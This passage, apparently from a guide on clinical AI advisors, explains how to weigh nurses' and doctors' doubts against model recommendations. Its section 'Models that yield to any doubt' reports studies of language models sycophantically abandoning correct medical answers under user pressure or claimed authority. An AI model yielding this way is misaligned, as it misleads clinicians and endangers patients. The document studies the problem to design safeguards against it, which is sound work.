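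Now suppose it reads: "The recommendation uses a kidney test from four days ago. Nurses have recorded less urine since yesterday. If kidney function has fallen, the drug could build up. A new test takes an hour." From this, Parker learns something specific about today's patient, why it would change the dose, and how to check. Suppose this combination occurred in 30% of past cases where the full dose was wrong and 5% of those where it was right. The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise the chance that the recommendation is wrong from 5% to 24%. The full dose is still probably right, but Parker has a good reason to order the test.

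A designer can check for generic counterarguments by pasting each one into the record of another patient with the same recommendation. If it still reads well there, it is probably not specific to either patient. A counterargument that is specific to its patient may reveal a fault in the advisor. For example, if the software can detect that the kidney test is out of date, it should request a new one before recommending a dose.

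The 3 on the second screen measures Parker's own doubt about the recommendation, but a 4 on the fifth screen may partly reflect what the machine has just written. Feeding that 4 back into the model as independent evidence would count the machine's argument twice.

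## Weighing a doubt against the model's recommendation

Once an operator has voiced a doubt, a person or a system has to decide how far it should change the advice. The rule for this is a single multiplication, but the multiplier is hard to find because operators and models often rely on the same evidence, and neither people nor language models are good at allowing for that overlap.

### Adding a doubt to a probability

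Suppose an advisor estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating within a day at 10% and recommends keeping the patient on the ward. The hospital moves patients to closer monitoring once the risk reaches 25%, which makes sense if missing a deterioration does three times as much harm as an unnecessary move. The patient's nurse then reports feeling uneasy. In the hospital's past records, nurses were uneasy six times as often about patients who deteriorated as about patients who did not, so the likelihood ratio for a nurse's unease is 6.

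The rule is

odds after the doubt = odds before the doubt × likelihood ratio.

A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 40%, so the patient should move.

This is correct only if the nurse and the model used separate evidence. If the nurse was uneasy mostly because of a fast pulse, which the model had already taken into account, the ratio should come from comparing patients whom the model rated as equally risky. If nurses were uneasy only twice as often about those who deteriorated as about those who didn't, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 18%, and the patient should stay.

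The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 patients whom the model puts at 10%, of whom 100 deteriorate.

| Likelihood ratio | Doubts about the 100 who deteriorate | Doubts about the 900 who do not | Risk after a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, ignoring shared evidence | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 2, allowing for it | 40 | 180 | 18% |

A nurse who answers that nothing seems wrong also provides information. Using the figures in the second row, that answer lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 7.7%. If the nurse doesn't answer, the estimate stays at 10%.

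The further the model's estimate is from the decision threshold, the stronger a doubt must be to change the decision. A threshold of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so for a patient at 10%, the doubt must multiply the odds by at least 3. The factor is only about 1.3 for a patient at 20%, but about 16 for a patient at 2%. A weak doubt can therefore change the decision in a close case, but it should hardly ever overturn a confident estimate.

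The smaller ratio has to come from local records, and the drop can be large, as it was for gut feelings about the English children with coughs.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the value of a second opinion depends on its independence from the first. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor and the AI were both reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, and always reacted to it the same way, the second flag would add nothing and the chance would stay at 6.5%.

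They measure informational overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The share of the person's cues that the AI has can be very different. Suppose an advisor uses 100 equally useful cues and a nurse uses 10, with 8 in common. The nurse has only 8% of the advisor's cues and so can learn a lot from it, but the advisor has 80% of the nurse's cues, so the nurse's doubt should change its estimate only a little.

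The theory is about people who receive AI advice and treat it as independent of what they already know, a mistake called correlation neglect. Each side's strength is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If the general background knowledge has precision τ₀, the person τ_H and the AI τ_A, and the overlap is λ, the average squared error of a person who makes this mistake is

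1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error the person would have if the evidence were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table applies the formulas to a case where the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's cues, and background knowledge and the person both have a precision of 1. Lower numbers are better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
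|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

In the first row, access to a weak AI makes the person slightly worse. The AI mostly repeats what the person already knows, and the person mistakes the repetition for confirmation. Amin and colleagues prove that this happens only when the overlap is above one half. Below that, even a weak AI contributes more new evidence than old, so advice always helps.

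In the third row, the AI is accurate enough to do better alone than with a person who counts evidence twice. In the model, if there is any overlap and people keep double-counting, this always happens once the AI is strong enough. Amin and colleagues therefore expect automation to prevail unless people learn to use AI better. When the overlap is very high (above 0.75 in this example), the person and the AI together never do better than the more accurate of the two alone.

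The last column shows that this prediction depends on people's habits. A person who allows for the overlap does better than the AI alone in every row, because the person still has some evidence the AI lacks. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training, interfaces that separate new evidence from familiar evidence, and AI systems built to predict what people miss.

This theory has no data behind its thresholds, and it assumes that people make only one mistake. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made two. They ignored the overlap between their own reading and the AI's, but they also gave the AI too little weight compared with themselves. The theory also compares only an AI working alone with a person who receives its advice. It leaves out an AI that receives the person's doubt and combines it with its own assessment, which might preserve the person's evidence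 while avoiding these mistakes.

Several operators' doubts can also rest on the same evidence. If three nurses are uneasy and each doubt has a ratio of 2, multiplying all three raises the patient's risk from 10% to 47%. But if all three nurses are uneasy because of the same remark at handover, their doubts should count only once, and the risk should be 18%. Asking more nurses wouldn't solve this. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a study of how to combine forecasts, points out that errors caused by shared information do not average out in a larger group. An advisor should therefore ask each nurse about their doubts separately, and also ask whether a colleague had already mentioned a worry.

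### When the machine does the combining

A designer who wants the machine to combine the evidence must decide what to ask the operator. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it has not used, rather than asking for the operator's own forecast. They call the answer a private information adjustment.

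The argument rests on the inconsistency that made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate than formulas fitted to their own judgments. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes. The patient has told the surgeon about an earlier operation that is not in the record, so the surgeon expects scar tissue to add 20 minutes. A complete forecast also requires the surgeon to estimate how long such operations usually take, and that estimate varies from day to day. Today the surgeon guesses 90 minutes, adds 20 and answers 110. The algorithm receives a forecast 10 minutes below its own and shortens its prediction, although the surgeon's private information was a reason to lengthen it. If asked only for an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction, the surgeon would have added 20 minutes.

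How much this matters depends on the sizes of the errors. Suppose that private facts typically change the length of an operation by 20 minutes, and that the algorithm predicts the usual length exactly. Suppose also that surgeons are typically off by 30 minutes about the usual length and by 10 minutes about the effect of the private fact. The machine learns from past operations how much weight to give the surgeon.

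| What the machine receives | Weight it should give | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20 minutes |
| The surgeon's own forecast | 0.29 of the difference from its own | 17 minutes |
| The surgeon's adjustment | 0.80 of the adjustment | 9 minutes |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions whenever people make random errors. The advantage grows with people's errors about the information they share with the algorithm, shrinks with their errors about their private information, and disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* also reports controlled experiments with students and paid online workers, which supported these theoretical results. Surgeons and nurses may be more consistent than students, in which case they would gain less from being asked for the adjustment.

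An advisor could ask, "How much higher or lower should the 10% be because of things this system has not used?" That would suit Dr. Parker, who knows about a particular bad experience with blood thinners, but not a nurse who can't tell where the unease came from and so can't leave out what the model has already used. Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on his worry about the Challenger launch either. For doubts like theirs, it is better to record a rating and let software learn from past cases how much weight to give it.

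Within each group of cases that a model cannot tell apart, the method that Alur and colleagues developed fits a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment. In the earlier example, where nurses had doubts about 10% of patients, 10% deteriorated, and 6% fell into both categories, the fitted risk is 60% after a doubt and 4.4% without one. In a group where doubts have no relation to outcomes, the slope is zero and a doubt does not change the predicted risk. The same nurse can therefore have a lot of influence over one kind of case and none over another.

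### When the person does the combining

In most of the systems described so far, the operator reads the recommendation and makes the final decision, so the operator has to combine the recommendation with their own judgment. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) suspected that people do this by always moving the same fraction of the way from their own prediction towards the algorithm's, whether or not they know something useful. Participants in their first online experiment predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They showed this bias, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

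Always moving the same fraction of the way toward an algorithm's prediction does harm, as an invented case shows. For each of two products, the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and a manager predicts 140. The manager knows that the first product will be in a television advertisement, a fact the algorithm hasn't used, and the product sells 140. The manager knows nothing special about the second product, and it sells 100. A manager who always goes halfway predicts 120 for both and is wrong by 20 each time, following the algorithm too closely on the first product and not closely enough on the second. Raising the fraction would reduce the error on the second product but increase it on the first.

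A nurse who always settles midway between their own judgment and the advisor's recommendation would give up part of a well-founded doubt and keep part of a baseless one. Urging the nurse to trust the advisor more, or less, would help with at most one of these errors.

In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. People who know what the algorithm used can tell whether their own information is new. The third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* also steered people away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of private information, and errors fell by 34%. An advisor could do the same by listing its inputs beside the recommendation and asking, "What do you know that is not on this list, and which way does it point?"

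In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment, participants had a private rating that they knew the AI lacked, but they gained less from it when they saw explanations of the AI's reasoning. A short list of the model's inputs, without such an explanation, probably interferes less with the operator's use of their own information.

Practice alone may not solve the problem. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a 1996 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, who asked people to forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach. People paid more attention to temperature data when temperature predicted sales better, but they did not use it as well as they could have or give it more weight as the experiment went on. In another experiment in the review, business students received rumours about future movements in a series of numbers. They used the true rumours successfully and soon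 recognised the false ones. After a false rumour, they discounted true ones only briefly.

### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

When people outside the laboratory override an algorithm, they often make things worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found in 2018 that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) cites a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of bail decisions, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it and the other 10% did better.

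People can have an advantage in some types of case even when their overrides do harm on average. In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of an automated tool reduced profits by about 6%. But overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage, for which the tool had little sales history. The medical equivalent would be a new drug or a rare disease, where the advisor has data on few similar patients.

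The size and direction of an adjustment also help to predict whether it will improve a forecast. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it, probably because people usually have a definite reason for a large change but often make small ones out of habit. Downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones, which suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic about sales. Doctors and nurses don't share this bias toward high numbers, so a hospital would have to look for its own staff's biases.

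All of these studies counted overrides, but a doubt comes earlier and is weaker. Letting operators record unease without rejecting the recommendation may avoid some of the harm, because the software can give a weak doubt a small weight, whereas an override gives the operator's view a weight of 1.

People may also override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the case. In Weitzner's theoretical model, a worker makes forecasts with an algorithm's help, and the employer tries to infer the worker's skill from the results. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove skill, so everyone would have a reason to override. The model's less skilled workers therefore sometimes reject advice that is better than their own judgment, especially when the algorithm is less certain. Operators who fear looking replaceable could likewise invent doubts, unlike first officers, who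 stay quiet for fear of looking foolish. A hospital that praises staff for catching the computer's mistakes should watch for this.

### Giving some operators more weight

If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, one option is to find those judges and listen only to them. The best-known procedure for weighting experts by performance is Cooke's Classical Model. It scores each expert on how well their stated uncertainty matches what happens and on how informative their answers are, then combines the two scores into a weight. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe the procedure as fairly demanding to run.

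Cooke's method usually gets these scores from test questions with known answers. Testing nurses on old cases would be quick, but a written case contains only what someone put in the record. The test would measure how well nurses read a chart, which the advisor can also do, rather than how much they notice at the bedside. A useful track record has to come from doubts about real patients, which accumulate slowly.

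Suppose 100 nurses are equally good, and each nurse's doubts are right 20% of the time. After ten doubts each, about 11 nurses will never have been right and about 12 will have been right four times or more, purely by chance. A hospital that ignored the first group and promoted the second would be acting on luck. It would also be slow to get better data. Nurses on the three Dutch surgical wards recorded 605 worries about patients with normal vital signs in a year, or about ten per nurse if 60 nurses shared the work.

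The usual remedy is to pull each person's record towards the group's average:

estimated accuracy = (correct doubts + k × group accuracy) / (all doubts + k).

The constant k is the number of doubts at which the nurse's own record and the group's average count equally. With k = 40 and a group accuracy of 20%, a nurse who was right in 4 of 10 doubts gets an estimate of 24%, and a nurse who was right in none of 10 gets 16%. A nurse who was right in 80 of 200 gets 37%. The designer should set k from past data, using a larger value the less nurses differ in skill.

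A nurse's accuracy also depends on the patients. A nurse in intensive care will be right more often than an equally perceptive nurse on a maternity ward, because more intensive care patients deteriorate. Designers should therefore compare nurses on patients whom the advisor rated as equally risky, and include the times when a nurse reported no doubt. Otherwise a nurse who speaks up only about dying patients will seem to have the best judgment.

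Because there is so little data on each nurse, a designer will usually do better to start with weights for types of doubt, such as doubts about breathing or about patients the nurse has cared for before, rather than for individual nurses. Individual weights also turn every doubt into a test of the nurse who raises it, which gives nurses a reason to keep quiet. If a hospital does use individual weights, it should not show them to managers.

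### Models that yield to any doubt

The designer of a formula chooses how much weight it gives a doubt, but a language model that reads "the nurse is uneasy" in plain text gives the doubt no fixed weight. It may abandon a correct recommendation simply because someone questioned it. This sycophancy is hard to separate from good behaviour, because an advisor that collects doubts should change its estimate when a doubt is informative. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet found a way to remove sycophancy without damaging useful updating.

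*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest medical measurement of how often models adopt a user's false claim, based on 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers took 500 health questions with verified answers and wrote a plausible false claim about each. The simulated user either included the claim in the question or raised it after the model had answered correctly. Models adopted the claim in 2.53% of trials when it was in the question and in 6.99% when it followed a correct answer.

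The average was 6.99%, but individual models ranged from 0.41% to 14.12%, and the rate varied even more between questions than between models. Including the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the average only from 7.80% to 6.30%. After the model had answered, users who cited no evidence succeeded more often (8.69%) than those who cited several invented sources (5.67%), possibly because the models examined the sources and detected problems. This is a problem for anyone collecting unexplained doubts, because those doubts also come without evidence.

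The user's claimed rank also mattered. After the model had answered, its odds of yielding were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson, but only 1.23 times as high when the user claimed to be a nurse. A language model left to weigh doubts might therefore give a doctor's mistaken hunch more influence than a nurse's correct one.

Models have yielded much more in other tests. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a small model that reads medical images gave up 96.1% of its correct answers, usually at the first objection, when a user posing as a specialist kept disagreeing. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's belief in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", displaced a model's correct leading diagnosis within one turn. These results come from different models, tasks and kinds of pressure,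 so they can't be averaged into a general figure for medical AI.

The strongest models also vary in how they respond to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*) tested eleven of them in about 760,000 replayed conversations, comparing each conversation that contained an objection with an identical one that left it out. Most of the questions were moral judgments about everyday behaviour. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user only questioned the answer, the increase was 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 for the question. Neither kind of objection moved Claude Opus 5. Across the models, how often a model yielded to one kind of objection was almost no help in predicting how often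 it yielded to the other.

A test in which users assert a wrong diagnosis may therefore be a poor guide to how an advisor will respond to "I'm uneasy about this dose". *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) likewise reports that some models challenged managers' flawed instructions while others went along with them. The designer has to test the model the advisor uses, with doubts worded as operators will word them.

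Huang and Zhang also found that models yielded about 40 points more often on questions where their own repeated answers were split than on questions where they always gave the same answer. Some extra movement on close questions is reasonable when an objection contains information, since a ratio of 2 can tip a near-even judgment but not a confident one, but the objections in this experiment contained none. A nurse's doubt should also count most in close cases, so it is most important there that the model distinguish informative doubts from uninformative ones.

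*BASIL* (2025) offers a way to measure the excess. It compares a model's probability when a belief is the user's with its probability when the same belief is a third party's. Suppose an advisor raises its estimate of a patient's risk from 10% to 18% when told that a nurse on another ward was uneasy, but to 27% when the uneasy nurse is the user. The extra nine points are due to the nurse being the user. A second test attaches doubts to past cases at random. These doubts contain no information, so if the advisor can't tell them from real ones and its estimates still get no worse, it must be ignoring doubts altogether.

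That second failure deserves as much attention as the first. The medical tests above used only false claims, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it could not learn from what a nurse had noticed.

### Fixing the estimate first

Because models anchor on clinicians' input, the advisor should produce its estimate before it sees the doubt. Producing it first in the same conversation is not enough, because models in the trials by Ping and colleagues yielded more often after they had already answered. Having the model write out its reasons also helps little. In Huang and Zhang's tests, doing so reduced the effect of a confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average.

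The software should instead store the estimate where the language model can't change it, and combine it with the doubt by formula. The language model can still do what it is good at, such as turning a nurse's sentence into an entry for the record. Suppose the nurse from the first example reports unease and adds that the patient has stopped eating:

1. The software runs the model on the record alone and stores the result, 10%.
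2. The language model extracts the new fact, "has eaten nothing since yesterday", and leaves out the nurse's opinion and job title.
3. The software adds the fact to the record and runs the model again in a fresh session. The risk is now 15%.
4. The software multiplies the new odds by the likelihood ratio for whatever unease the new fact does not explain.

The software can also count evidence twice in the last step. The nurse's doubt had a ratio of 2 before the model included the missed meals, but part of that doubt was about the meals. If the software still uses 2, the risk rises to 26% and the patient moves to closer monitoring. If the ratio for the rest of the doubt is 1.5, the risk is 21% and the patient stays on the ward.

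Few hospitals have the records to tell a ratio of 1.5 from one of 2. Until a hospital does, its advisor can separately show the doctor the stored estimate, the new fact and the nurse's remaining unease. A single combined percentage would look more exact but rest on a weight nobody had measured.

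## Deciding how often to ask and what a doubt should trigger

When an advisor is wrong 5% of the time, a nurse's doubt with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance that the advisor is wrong to 14%. If the advisor has recommended a full dose of blood thinners, the hospital has to decide whether a 14% chance of error justifies another blood test, a call to the pharmacist or withholding the drug. It also has to decide how often to ask for doubts, because people who answer the same question all day stop thinking about it.

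### Matching the response to the strength of the doubt

A doubt can lead to a note in the record, a recheck by the model, one more test, a review by a second person, a delay or a stop, listed roughly from least to most burdensome. Each response has a threshold probability, the chance of an error at which the response becomes worthwhile. A hospital that would accept up to nine unnecessary blood tests to catch one wrong dose has a threshold of 10%. The figures below are for an invented example in which the advisor gets a drug's dose wrong 5% of the time.

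| Response | Unnecessary responses the hospital would accept per error caught | Threshold probability | Likelihood ratio the doubt needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the record | 999 | 0.1% | Any doubt will do |
| Recheck by the model | 99 | 1% | Any doubt will do |
| One more test | 9 | 10% | 2.1 |
| Second person | 7 | 12.5% | 2.7 |
| Delay | 3 | 25% | 6.3 |
| Stop | 1 | 50% | 19 |

The nurse's doubt justifies a test and a call to the pharmacist, but not a delay in giving the drug. If the test would delay the drug, the hospital should also weigh the harm of that delay.

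A weak doubt can justify a response if the hospital would lose little should the doubt prove wrong. It loses even less if staff can undo the response. Dr. Parker can give a postponed dose an hour later, but can't take back a dose that has caused a bleed. Cancelling the treatment may let the clot grow, so it needs a much stronger doubt. Stopping also tends to do more harm the later it happens, as in a takeoff, so an advisor that asks early leaves the operator with less harmful ways to respond.

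A minor response can also show whether a more disruptive one is justified. Suppose the nurse's doubt raises the chance of an error to 14%, which is enough to justify a kidney test but not a delay. The test comes back abnormal for 70% of patients whose full dose is wrong and 14% of those whose full dose is right. An abnormal result raises the chance of an error to 44%, which is enough to justify a delay. A normal result lowers it to about 5%, where it was before the nurse spoke.

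The two easiest responses to a doubt, having the model recheck its answer and adding a note, may achieve nothing. A model that rereads the same record will mostly repeat its answer, so a recheck needs a new fact or a different model. A note may go unread. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, pharmacy software at a specialist hospital intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 0.99% of those that triggered a reminder. The hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so the strength of the alert doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, the reminders stopped so few prescriptions that a similar note would be a poor way to tell a doctor that a nurse is uneasy.

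### Net benefit

To compare ways of raising alarms, a hospital has to weigh the true alarms against the false ones. Net benefit does this with the threshold probability, p:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × p / (1 − p)) / number of cases.

If staff are willing to check as many as ten patients to find one in danger, the threshold probability p is 10%, and each false alarm subtracts one ninth of what a true alarm adds. Checking nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to catching two events per 100 patients with no false alarms.

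In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning Score*, Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to 313 patients in a hospital near Brussels. Nurses rated nine signs, such as lethargy, a change in skin colour or a staring gaze, and a total of 5 or more counted as an alarm. The National Early Warning Score, which uses vital signs, also raised an alarm at 5. Within 24 hours, ten patients had died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or gone unexpectedly to intensive care.

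The nurses' scale flagged nine of the ten, with 22 false alarms, while the vital-signs score flagged three, with about eight. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients, calculated from these counts at three thresholds.

| Alarm | Events caught | False alarms | p = 10% | p = 14.3% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-signs score | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Nurses' scale | 9 | 22 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
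| Either one | 10 | 28 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 2.1 |

The last row is based on the inference that the seven patients with an alarm from the vital signs but not from the nurses included the one event that the nurses' scale missed. The published counts don't show whether they did. If they did not, adding the vital signs would bring seven false alarms and no benefit at any threshold. But Haegdorens and colleagues found that responding to either alarm was best for hospitals willing to evaluate more than seven patients per event, and that the nurses' scale alone was best below seven. That fits one event and six false alarms among the seven patients, which would make the two options tie at seven evaluations per event, where p is one in seven, or 14.3%.

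The best alarm depends on how many calls the hospital can answer. A hospital with a full-time emergency team should respond to either signal. One with a single doctor on call might respond only to the nurses' scale, although nurses would still take vital signs. Even the scale is not worth using if p is above 29%, because only 9 of its 31 alarms were right.

### How little ten events can prove

The scale caught 90% of the events, but with only ten events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. For the vital-signs score, it runs from 7% to 65%. If the inference about the tenth event is right, the scale alone caught seven events, the vital signs alone caught one, and both caught two. If the two alarms were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. Haegdorens and colleagues also compared the scores across all possible cut-offs and found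 a significant advantage for the scale (p = 0.038). The case for combining the two depends on a single patient, whose event apparently only the vital signs caught.

More patients would not fix every problem. Nurses filled in the scale at admission when they could, and also when a patient worried them, so the sample may contain too many worrying patients. The scale had flagged all five patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, but a worried nurse can help bring about such a transfer. The emergency team came to 21 of the 31 patients with an alarm from the scale. A hospital should therefore use this study's method with its own counts.

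### The cost of asking

The table above leaves out the nurses' time. Suppose the scale takes one minute, and the hospital is willing to use 500 minutes of nursing time to catch one event it would otherwise miss. Asking about every patient then takes nursing time equivalent to two events per 1,000 patients, which lowers the scale's net benefit at a 25% threshold from 5.3 to 3.3. If the form took five minutes, the deduction would be 10, and asking about everyone would do more harm than good. The vital-signs score takes no extra time because nurses already collect it, and neither does a system such as CONCERN, which infers worry from existing records.

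It is harder to put a value on operators' attention than on their time. People habituate to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, responding to it less and less. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make dismissal automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter. It reports that some override rates for medication alerts exceed 90%.

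Some needless alerts come from faulty design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears when physicians start checking a new patient's home medications before pharmacists have finished their part. Another appears by accident when an outpatient provider opens a patient's record.

A clinician who overrides an alert may still have considered it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in kidney patients, but their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement first. Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number of them and 55% admitted to dismissing some without reading them.

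Software developers who use AI agents are similarly asked for permission each time the agent wants to run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To test whether users would reject a dangerous command, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

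Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. But the decline within a session is consistent with habituation, and a nurse might see 50 questions in a few shifts.

The danger in asking nurses for doubts is that they may start to answer "no" automatically. Suppose that attentive nurses report doubts about 40% of the patients who deteriorate and 20% of the others. If they then answer half the questions with an automatic "no", the figures fall to 20% and 10%. The likelihood ratio of a doubt is still 2, but nurses now report doubts about only half as many of the patients who deteriorate. A hospital that monitors only whether reported doubts are right would miss this change, so it should also track how often nurses report doubts and how quickly they answer.

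A "no" also becomes less informative. For a patient with a 10% risk, an attentive "no" lowers the estimate to 7.7%, but one from this mixture lowers it only to 9.0%. An advisor that still lowered it to 7.7% would understate the risk.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Asking every time gives the most complete record, which a hospital needs at the start to find out whether doubts are informative. A trial of a few weeks on selected wards may be enough for common outcomes, though not for rare ones. As a permanent rule, asking every time causes the most fatigue.

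If the advisor asks only when the model is unsure, it asks in cases where a weak doubt can change the decision. But the model's uncertainty is based on the record. If a patient has told only the nurse about a bad reaction, that reaction does not raise the model's uncertainty, and the advisor will not ask about the case where the nurse could help most.

Asking when the stakes are high avoids this problem, because a designer can list dangerous drugs and irreversible procedures in advance. Suppose the advisor is wrong about 5% of laxative doses and 1% of blood-thinner doses, but a wrong dose of blood thinner does 100 times as much harm. If nurses are equally good at catching both errors, a question about the blood thinner prevents 20 times as much harm on average as a question about the laxative.

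People may also think harder about important questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Users who approve nearly every small request still reject many larger ones, though importance may not be the only reason, since plans also contain more to disagree with.

An advisor could also intervene when the operator seems too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients from their symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that was right 64% or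 71% of the time.

Trust affected how people used the next piece of advice. Doctors who had disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then let the AI adapt to people's trust. If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rate at which people switched to wrong advice and the rate at which they refused correct advice.

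The paper's headline reduction of up to 38% came from showing supporting explanations to people with low trust. For people with high trust, showing reasons against the AI's answer cut inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing those reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse than with no intervention. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high. An experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, gave similar results.

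These experiments support choosing the moment, but each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people, and nobody asked them for their doubts. The method also relied on asking about trust after every problem, and designers are trying to avoid that kind of repeated question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's recent record, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Doctors also rarely learn within seconds whether a diagnosis was right. High trust may also be reasonable when an advisor is right 95% of the time.

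Asking at random catches few errors, but it shows what the other rules miss. Suppose a hospital's advisor makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 100 of them are high-stakes or close to a decision threshold. It could ask about all 100 and a random 5% of the other 900, for a total of 145 questions. Each randomly chosen case represents 20 cases. If doubts in the random sample reveal two wrong recommendations in a month, asking about all of the other cases would probably have revealed about 40. An estimate based on two errors is very rough, but the hospital couldn't make one without the random sample.

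Random questions also make operators less likely to assume that all is well when the advisor doesn't ask. They will learn to assume this if it asks only when it is unsure. Operators should also have a button for raising a doubt at any time, since no rule will pick every case that worries them.

Asking in high-stakes cases, close cases and a small random sample seems the most sensible starting point, though nobody has compared these rules for collecting doubts. A hospital should also limit the number of questions per shift and remove those that never change anything. Removing questions takes deliberate effort. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the staff who ran a hospital's alerts judged an alert a success if it worked as designed, regardless of its effect on patients, and they retired few old ones. Yet when the hospital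 in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly.

### Who sees a doubt and who has to answer it

A logged doubt can help a patient only if someone reads it in time. But the nurse who wrote it may worry about leaving a record of false alarms, and the doctor who received it may worry about a record of ignored warnings. The hospital can reduce both fears by deciding in advance who sees which parts of the log.

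| Person | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor responsible for the decision | The doubt, in wording the nurse has approved | Records a response before a deadline |
| The nurse who raised it | The response, and later the outcome | Can raise the doubt again with someone more senior |
| The safety team | Doubts and outcomes, without names | Checks for faults in the advisor and for doubts that got no response |
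| The nurse's manager | Totals for the ward | Has no access to individual records |

The hospital should not promise complete secrecy, because a court may be able to order it to hand over the log after a patient comes to harm.

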